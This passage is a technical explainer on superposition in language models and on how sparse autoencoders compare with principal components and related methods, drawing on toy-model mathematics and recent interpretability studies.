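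Having more features than dimensions also limits linear probes. The codes for "is an animal" and "is plural" were 53 degrees apart, yet probes read both features exactly, because there were only two features in two dimensions. With more than d codes, some weighted sum of them is always zero, and changing the features' strengths in those proportions leaves the activation vector unchanged. No set of linear probes can then recover every strength. AᵀA has no inverse in this case, which is how Elhage and colleagues define superposition. Codes can also overlap without superposition, as the evaluative scales in Llama did: their meanings are correlated, and the space had enough dimensions for all of them.

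### Three features in a plane

The smallest symmetrical case in a plane has three features, with codes 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Every pair of codes has a dot product of −½. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the vector h with that feature's code, passed through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If every active feature has strength 1, the readings are as follows.

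| Active features | Vector h | Dot products with a₁, a₂, a₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the feature is read exactly. When two are active, only those two are detected, each at half its strength. When three are active, they cancel out, and the readout is the same as for text with none of them.

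The vector still contains enough information to recover the correct strengths, despite the half-strength readings. Subtracting the lowest of the three dot products from each and multiplying by ⅔ turns ½, ½, −1 into 1, 1, 0. This works for any non-negative strengths as long as at least one of the three features is absent. But it requires comparing the dot products with one another, which a ReLU applied to each separately can't do.

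PCA finds nothing to work with here. If the features are independent and each has variance σ², the covariance matrix is

C = σ²(a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + a₃a₃ᵀ) = 1.5σ²I

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is 1.5σ² in every direction of the plane, so chance variation in the sample decides which axes PCA returns. Doubling the variance of the first feature helps only partly. The first component then lies along a₁, but the second has to be orthogonal to it, which makes it a contrast between features 2 and 3. It lies 30 degrees from the line of each.

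### When sparse features can be recovered

Compressed sensing is the study of how to reconstruct a long vector from a smaller number of measurements. Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho developed it in the mid-2000s. Reconstruction is impossible in general, but it becomes possible if the vector is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. For a language model, the long vector is the list of feature strengths x, and the measurements are the d coordinates of h = Ax.

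Suppose that at most k features are active in any text. Two different lists of strengths can never produce the same vector if every set of 2k codes is linearly independent. To see why, subtract one list from the other. The difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so if both lists gave the same h, those 2k codes would have a weighted sum of zero. A condition that is easier to check uses the largest cosine between any two codes, ignoring its sign. If this is μ, recovery is guaranteed when

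k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the triangle, μ is ½, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. Recovering two was possible because the strengths could not be negative. If they could be negative, feature 3 at strength −1 would give the same vector as features 1 and 2 at strength 1.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and random codes typically do far better. With high probability, about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions are enough. The number of dimensions needed grows almost in proportion to k, the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with m, the total number of features.

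A rough calculation suggests that language models could be in this range. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The smallest had about a million learned directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. With k = 300 and m = 1 million, the formula gives about 5,000 dimensions, an ordinary width for a large model. However, the training penalises active directions, so the figure of 300 is not an independent measurement of sparsity. The reconstructions also explained as little as 65% of the variance, and the unexplained part may be much less sparse.

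The theory assumes that the codes are known and that an algorithm can search for the sparsest explanation of each vector. Finding unknown codes requires stronger conditions. A transformer layer does not perform this search, so it probably either handles fewer simultaneous features or reads them with more noise.

### The toy model

Researchers had speculated about superposition for years before Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn it. Each input to their networks was a list of m artificial features. A feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list to d numbers and tried to rebuild it:

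h = Wx, then x′ = Wᵀh + b or x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' codes, and b holds a learned offset for each feature. The only difference between the linear version and the other is the ReLU. Both minimise

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Importance stands in for the fact that some features matter more than others for a model's predictions.

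With 20 features in five dimensions, the linear version gave orthogonal codes to the five most important features and dropped the rest, for which it always output the average. This is close to what PCA would do, with importance deciding which features to keep. Adapting the theory of Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues wrote the linear version's loss as roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

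where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their codes overlap. In a linear network, the benefit of an additional feature beyond the d-th never covers the cost of the interference.

A ReLU changes the balance. When only feature i is active, at strength 1, the second sum becomes

Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

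Negative overlaps now cause no error, and a slightly negative offset also removes the error from small positive ones. Sparsity matters because these errors disappear completely only when one feature is active at a time. If each of 20 independent features is active 5% of the time, 41% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active 1% of the time, the share falls to 9%.

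The trained networks behaved accordingly: when every feature was always active, the ReLU version kept the most important features and dropped the others, as the linear one did. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by letting their codes overlap, starting with the less important ones. With five features in two dimensions, each absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

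The trade-off is simple enough to calculate for two features in one dimension. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I, no greater than 1, and let each be active with probability p. The network could reserve the dimension for the first feature and guess the average for the second, at an expected loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). Or it could give them the opposite codes 1 and −1. Reconstruction is then perfect unless both are active, when each feature's reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6, so sharing the dimension is better if

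p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

Two equally important features should share a dimension if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold drops to 16%. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of sharp boundary both by calculation and in trained networks. At the boundary, the best arrangement changes abruptly from one solution to the other.

For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the 120-degree triangle. Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

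Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the code scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔ of a dimension, and one in an opposite pair gets ½. In networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at these and a few other fractions, such as ⅖ for pentagons. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that this regularity may be at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Real features also differ in frequency and importance, which distorts the shapes.

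Correlation between features also affects the arrangement. The network gave orthogonal codes to features that always occurred together if there was room. With less room it put them side by side, and with still less it merged them. A merged pair a and b shares the direction (a + b)/√2, which is their first principal component. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite codes. In the toy model, dense and correlated features favour a PCA-like solution, while sparse ones favour superposition.

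In one of these experiments, 20 features were split into two groups of ten, and features in the same group occurred together. A network with ten dimensions gave each group a nearly orthogonal set of codes, so almost all the overlap was between groups. On texts that involve only one group, PCA might therefore separate features that it would mix in the full data, provided that their variances differ.

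### Polysemantic neurons

Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would make such neurons unavoidable in a layer with more features than neurons, but the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out other possible causes. Suppose x and y are the values of two features, and two neurons have activations (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features and their codes are orthogonal.

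In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and that most neurons aren't polysemantic. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the original examples. The essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treated each neuron as two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

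These percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation the auditor counts. Cammarata calls them a rough guide and explains many apparent mixtures as extensions of a neuron's earlier meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call these inputs unrelated.

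The experiments on image models bear more directly on superposition, because Cammarata retrained the same network in different forms. The last layer of InceptionV1, the model used in much of the early work, had almost no interpretable neurons. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car that had separate neurons in larger versions. These results are evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together. They fit the toy model's results on correlated features quite well, since merging kinds of car that share most of their properties resembles the collapse of such features into their principal component.

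*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components gave a more complete and understandable explanation of the activations than single neurons did. If Cammarata is right about architecture, this result may not carry over to current models.

### How many neurons matter at once

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, used a different measure on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a written description of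 a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because a roughly correct description would also pass.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply covering 23 open models, found that how sparse they are depends on the model. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share rose from 7.8% to 12% when the count included a block that processes every token.

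The sparsity figures in the two studies do not establish what the remaining neurons represent. A neuron that is active on few tokens could still respond to two unrelated things, both rare, and rare features are the ones that the toy model puts into superposition. The 90% estimate therefore needs a separate test, in which independent readers check the labels on new text.

### What neurons write

A neuron in a feed-forward block adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined what this contribution meant in each case they sampled. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of those cases.

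One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, since password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases. The result is consistent with Cammarata's, but the two figures measure different quantities. Cammarata classified neurons by their overall role, while Shone and Dunlap counted individual uses, and a neuron could add one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others without adding both at once.

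Single neurons are not always the best way to detect a feature. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This would be expected if a broad property such as harmfulness involves more than one neuron, because a trained classifier can combine many directions.

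Both sets of findings contradict the claim that neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. They are compatible with superposition in the residual stream and may even support it, because the more distinct features the neurons represent, the more features must share the stream's dimensions. Each feed-forward block of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, all of which write to the same 5,120 dimensions. If 90% of them each represent one feature, a single block writes over 20,000 features, about four times as many as can have orthogonal codes. The argument would fail if most of these features were duplicates, or if many neurons wrote nearly the same vector, as several neurons might for "John".

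Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws a similar division. In models near full capacity, Linsefors expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons of the MLP (another name for a feed-forward block), because the residual stream needs it much more and using it everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. Linsefors also notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues split up a small model's weights, they found fewer active parts in the feed-forward blocks than neurons.

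Crowding in the residual stream also affects the weights. The direct effect of one feature on a later one depends on the dot product between the first feature's write direction and the second's read direction. When there are too many features for all their directions to be orthogonal, some unrelated features will have non-zero dot products. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that even a perfect list of features would not remove them. Many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. An analyst who read only the weights could mistake these connections for part of the model's computation.

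### Single coordinates of the residual stream

A stronger challenge would be evidence that the residual stream's own coordinates are features, since there are only d of them. In *Bag of Dims* (2026), Nalagatla argued that these coordinates already provide a usable basis without a learned rotation. Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through a model by itself and recorded only the sign of each coordinate. For a category such as animals, 50 example tokens determined which coordinates to use and which sign to expect for each. A token's score was the share of those coordinates with the expected sign.

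Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Over 175 categories in four language models, the combined scores had average AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99, while the best single coordinate for each category averaged about 0.8. A trained linear probe improved on the combined score's AUC by only 0.018.

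The difference between 0.8 and 0.98 comes from combining many coordinates, and a combination of coordinates is a direction. Counting sign agreements amounts to taking the dot product of the token's signs with a list of expected signs, so each category is still encoded across many axes. In a search without labels, Nalagatla found 1,500 features in Qwen 3.5-4B, each using about 900 of the model's 2,560 coordinates. The average coordinate therefore belonged to more than 500 features, which is far from one feature per axis.

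Interventions supported the same conclusion. While the model ran, reversing the signs of a feature's coordinates suppressed words from that category, but only when Nalagatla reversed more than roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. This also affected other features, unless Nalagatla left out the coordinates they shared. The features are therefore entangled in that basis.

Nalagatla gives two reasons to think that superposition is unnecessary, but neither is conclusive. The first is that the coordinates are nearly independent. Knowing the sign of one provided, on average, less than 0.006 bits of information about the sign of another, out of a possible 1 bit. But the two coordinates in the 120-degree example are also uncorrelated, and they carry three features. The second is that D coordinates allow 3^D − 1 different sign patterns, far more than any model needs. But a coordinate can have only one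 sign at a time. If two features are active together and need opposite signs on a shared coordinate, one of them doesn't get the sign it needs, which is also interference.

High combined scores also don't show that the original axes are special. Two vectors separated by an angle θ are expected to have matching signs on a share 1 − θ/π of randomly chosen axes. Counting sign agreements over many axes therefore measures the angle between vectors, whichever axes one uses, and the combined scores could stay high after a random rotation of the whole residual stream. The score of the best single coordinate is more informative, because a substantial drop after such a rotation would show that the model's own axes align better with semantic categories than arbitrary axes do. With a best score of 0.8, though, the model's axes would still be far from representing one feature each.

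## Sparse dictionaries compared with principal components

The main candidate for the "similar method" in the fourth premise is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns as many directions as the analyst chooses, whereas PCA is limited to one per dimension. The SAE reconstructs each activation vector from only a few of its directions.

### The objective

An analyst trains an SAE on recorded activation vectors, which leaves the language model itself unchanged. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this form:

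c = ReLU(Mh + b), then h′ = Mᵀc

Here h is the activation vector and h′ its reconstruction. Each row of M is a direction of length 1, c lists how strongly each direction is active, and b holds an offset for each direction. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖h − h′‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

averaged over millions of vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, and a larger α gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. The rows have to keep length 1, because otherwise training could lengthen the directions and shrink the strengths to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

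PCA minimises only the first term. Without the ReLU, offsets and penalty, and with only k rows in M, the best reconstruction of centred data is its projection onto the first k principal components. The methods therefore differ in what they assume about directions and strengths.

| Method | Number of directions | Angles between them | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | At most d | Right angles | Either sign, uncorrelated |
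| ICA | At most d | Any | Either sign, as independent as possible |
| Non-negative factorisation | Usually fewer than d | Any | Never negative |
| SAE | Usually more than d | Any | Never negative, mostly zero |

Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Lee and Seung popularised in 1999, falls between principal components and sparse dictionaries. It allows no negative numbers in the directions or the strengths, so it can only build a vector by adding parts. This rules out most rotations and often leaves many strengths at zero, but the method's basic objective doesn't reward sparsity. It needs data without negative values, such as word counts or neuron activations after a ReLU, so it does not apply directly to the residual stream.

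The SAE's penalty on total strength favours the true codes in the example of three features with codes 120 degrees apart in a plane, where PCA had no preferred axes. Suppose only the second feature is active, so that h = (−½, √3/2). An SAE that has this code among its directions reconstructs h with a total strength of 1. An SAE whose directions run both ways along the two axes reconstructs h just as well, but uses strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. In general, the total strength is at least the length of the reconstructed vector, and the two are equal only if every active direction points the same way as that vector.

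The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature of strength 1, minimising (1 − c)² + αc gives c = 1 − α/2. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each vector.

### Interpretability scores

Cunningham and colleagues compared methods on the residual stream of Pythia-70M using an automated test. GPT-4 read text fragments in which a direction was active and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the direction would be on other fragments, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real values. The team scored 150 directions from each method.

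In the early layers, SAE directions scored far higher than principal components, independent components (ICA), single coordinates or random directions. ICA was the best alternative. The SAE's lead shrank with depth, until it scored about the same as ICA in layer 4 and had only a minimal advantage in the final layer. The test may partly explain this, since features near the output are often easier to explain by what they make the model predict than by the text that activates them. The SAE's scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in layer 1, which are in no particular order, scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

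SAEs with fewer directions than the model has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the extra directions can't be what made the features interpretable. Sparsity is the likelier cause. ICA came second, which fits this explanation because it also searches for directions on which most values are small and a few are extreme.

The SAEs lost information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (A perplexity of 40 is roughly equivalent to choosing uniformly among 40 tokens.) Accuracy and sparsity also traded off smoothly as α varied. Since no setting stood out, they took this as some evidence that activation vectors have no single correct sparse description.

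### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

Comparing accuracy is fairer when every method uses the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan allowed 64 per token and measured the share of variance outside the first principal component that each method left unexplained. They excluded that component because massive activations give it so much variance that it would hide everything else.

Fixed PCA uses the next 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA uses the 64 components with the largest scores for each token. The SAEs were TopK SAEs with four times as many directions as dimensions.

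| Model | Variance in first component | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The adaptive PCA column separates two advantages of the SAE. Like the SAE, adaptive PCA can use different directions for different tokens, but it lacks the SAE's larger set of learned directions, which need not be orthogonal. In GPT-2 the two advantages matter about equally. In Llama, choosing components separately for each token lowers the unexplained share by only 0.11, and using the learned directions lowers it by a further 0.34.

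The same number of coefficients can carry different amounts of information, though, because the choice of directions is also informative. Choosing 64 of GPT-2's 3,072 directions conveys more information than choosing 64 of 767 components, and fixed PCA conveys none this way because it uses the same components for every input.

The usual measure of accuracy, the share of total variance explained, makes SAEs look much better than this table does. If the first component accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor is about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

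### When only one sparse dictionary fits

A good reconstruction does not show that the directions are the model's own features. The first 64 principal components can be rotated within their subspace and still reconstruct the data equally well, and a different dictionary might also do as well as the one that training found. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that under certain conditions no different dictionary could do as well.

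They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K of M features, with nonnegative strengths. They also require that no combination of up to 2K feature directions comes close to cancelling out, so that each vector determines its strengths. Every set of K features must also occur together somewhere, with strengths varied enough that the resulting vectors do not all fall into a few smaller subspaces.

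According to the theorem, any other dictionary that reproduces all the vectors exactly, and whose directions also do not cancel out, needs at least K active features per vector. If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K active features for some vectors. If it has M directions and uses at most K at a time, it is the original dictionary with its entries reordered. A computer has checked the proof.

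PCA has no counterpart to this result, because rotating its components does not make its description longer. Locatello and colleagues proved that any unsupervised method needs an extra assumption, and sparsity is an assumption of the kind they require.

But the theorem is conditional. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that such features exist, and that one could even take its strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The theorem also requires every set of K features to occur, which is especially hard to believe of language. No noun form is unambiguously singular and plural at once, and nothing is a dog without being an animal. SAEs also fall far short of exact reconstruction, given the unexplained variance in the table above.

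### What a small dictionary recovers

Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, and it is probably larger than any dictionary. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove what they call the recovery principle, which covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all but the m most common features. A nearly optimal dictionary with m directions and the right sparsity then contains a close match for every feature with

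pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C depends on how close the match has to be but not on m or M. This requires each feature to occur a reasonable share of the time without any given other feature.

They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and may invent only a few words. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful than a single word for "sidewalk and tree". With the single word, the person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone. Both options therefore require two words, but the separate words are useful in more situations.

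The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, T(m) is proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers only about the √(m/C) most common features. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions, that is 128 features if C is 1, and fewer if C is larger. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the features than the theorem guarantees.

The principle nevertheless predicts a difference between SAEs and PCA. Two SAE dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used five collections of text, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and another with only the other datasets. They trained an SAE with 16,384 directions and ran PCA on each collection, then counted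 two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match in the dictionary from another collection. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Random directions in such large spaces would almost never match. The result also answers an old objection to latent semantic analysis, that its dimensions changed with the corpus.

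The low figures for PCA are evidence against treating individual principal components as features, but they do not show that the leading subspace depends on the corpus. Components with similar variances rotate easily, so two corpora could produce nearly the same leading subspace and still have few matching components.

The theory also predicts that common features survive as the dictionary grows. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Agreement between the two embedding models was lower. Of the 131,072 features in each model's largest dictionary, about 11,000 had a counterpart in the other model that was active on the same texts, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, where an SAE has to represent each token instead of a whole text.

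### Features that occur together

The recovery principle fails for two features that always occur together, and a short calculation shows why. If the features have codes a₁ and a₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂, then for any λ above zero

x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ = (x₁ + λx₂)a₁ + x₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The same activation vector can be a sum of different feature directions, even with the same number of active features and no negative strengths. For example, (2, 1) is 2 times (1, 0) plus (0, 1), but it is also 3 times (1, 0) plus (−1, 1). We can't tell from the activation vectors alone which pair of directions the model uses. If the two strengths also keep a fixed ratio, one direction is enough to describe the vectors, so even the number of features is uncertain.

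One-way dependence causes a milder form of the problem. Because "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, the equation applies with "animal" as the first feature. A large enough dictionary can still have one feature that is active for all animals and another that is active only for dogs, as Peng and colleagues prove for a simple hierarchy. But the direction for "dog" remains uncertain, because subtracting any multiple of the "animal" direction gives an equally valid one.

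Small dictionaries merge correlated features. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the features pet, dog and cat. Suppose these have orthogonal codes p, d and c, and half of the vectors are p + d and half are p + c.

| Directions available | Best choice | Active per vector | Squared length reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2p + d + c | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | p + d and p + c | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | p, d and c | 2 | 100% |

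The directions in the table still have to be scaled to length 1. A dictionary with one direction learns the first principal component of the uncentred data, so it has no advantage over PCA. With two directions, no feature is active for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can separate all the features, but a penalty on total strength discourages this, because each vector's total strength is 2 with three separate directions and only √2, or about 1.41, with the merged pair. The separate directions become worthwhile only if some texts mention pets without specifying which kind.

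Real dictionaries behave similarly. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 directions, one feature was active both for texts about mathematical transforms and for a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (two factions in the Transformers films). The dictionary with 131,072 directions had separate features for the word "transform", the films, and electrical transformers.

The features for initial letters showed the same three stages as the pet example. With 512 directions, a single feature was active for at least 88% of the inputs starting with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the corresponding feature was active for only 24 to 39% of the inputs starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", which now had their own features. With 131,072, a feature for the initial "a" was again active for at least 93% of each group, alongside the more specific features. The drop at 2,048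 directions disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features per text, so the main cause was too strict a limit on that number.

Some overlap between SAE directions may therefore come from the dictionary and not from the model. When Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, directions for other San Francisco landmarks lay near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that each of these directions had absorbed a shared San Francisco feature. In their own dictionaries, the median cosine between directions for initial letters fell from 0.144 with 32,768 directions to 0.008 with 131,072.

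But nearly orthogonal directions do not clearly support the third premise either. If the model's codes for "dog" and "cat" both contained part of the code for "pet", a dictionary could subtract that part from each and reconstruct every vector equally well. When features depend on one another like this, an SAE can show which texts activate a feature, but not whether the model has a separate code for it.

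### Dictionaries that differ between runs

PCA always gives the same components for the same data, unless some components explain equal variance. SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

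That figure depends on the definition of a match and on the type of SAE. Delisle and Tan required only a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between a feature's direction and one in the other dictionary. In nine models, TopK SAEs shared 47–66% of their features. In the eight models for which they also trained SAEs with a penalty on strength, those SAEs shared 69–85%.

Much of the instability seems to concern the choice of axes within a subspace. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, Gerasimov and colleagues reported in 2026 that the subspaces spanned by SAE features mostly recur between runs even when the individual features do not. The stable features also carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. Similarly, when mammal/fish and flower/tree tied in the four-word table, the data determined a plane but not the axes within it. Sparsity determines the axes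 for some features, though evidently not for all.

Delisle and Tan found that the features that seemed most important were less stable across runs than typical features. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The cause is the first principal component. Suppose a massive activation puts a large value a along the direction v. An SAE can represent it with v alone, or with two directions tilted away from v by an angle θ on opposite sides:

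av = [a / (2 cos θ)] × (v cos θ + u sin θ) + [a / (2 cos θ)] × (v cos θ − u sin θ)

Here u can be any direction orthogonal to v, because the two features' contributions along u cancel. A TopK SAE does not penalize larger strengths, so every choice of u and θ is equally good, and different runs learn different ones. Removing one feature leaves the other's contribution along u uncancelled, which adds an error of size (a/2) tan θ. When θ is 60 degrees, this error is 87% as large as the massive activation. Both features therefore look essential, even though neither means anything by itself.

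A penalty on strength should solve the problem, because the total strength is a / cos θ, which is smallest when θ is zero. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs, the proportion of top-50 features shared between runs rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The two Gemma 2 models, whose first components are the least dominant, did not have the problem even without the penalty.

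Another solution combines the two methods. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the component back to the reconstruction. In every affected model, at least 73% of the top 50 features then recurred. The unexplained variance outside the component also fell, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models. PCA is the better tool for this one direction, whose huge variance makes it easy to identify. But across whole dictionaries, only 44 to 68% of features were shared, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked features but little of the instability in the others.

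### More data

More training data makes SAE features more reproducible, even when it no longer improves the reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstructions from the SAEs trained on 25 million tokens preserved the model's predictions about as well as those from the SAEs trained on 500 million. Scores on automated interpretability and several other tests did not rise consistently with more data.

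Two features counted as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the weights that detect them and between the directions that reconstruct them. The table gives the share of features in Gemma 2 2B that had a match in the full-data dictionary. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with penalty |
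|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These percentages may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

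Two features can also be matched even though they respond to unrelated text. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the small run responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if the runs have the same objective, the samples become representative, training reaches the best solution, and all best solutions contain the same features. More data helps make the samples representative but has no effect on whether all best solutions contain the same features. If two different dictionaries are equally good, as with features that always occur together, training on more text of the same kind will not determine which one is learned.

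### Features that are active too often

SAEs are designed on the assumption that each feature is absent from most text, but some of the directions they learn are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense features were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace that the dense features span and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features as before. The residual stream itself must therefore contain something active much of the time.

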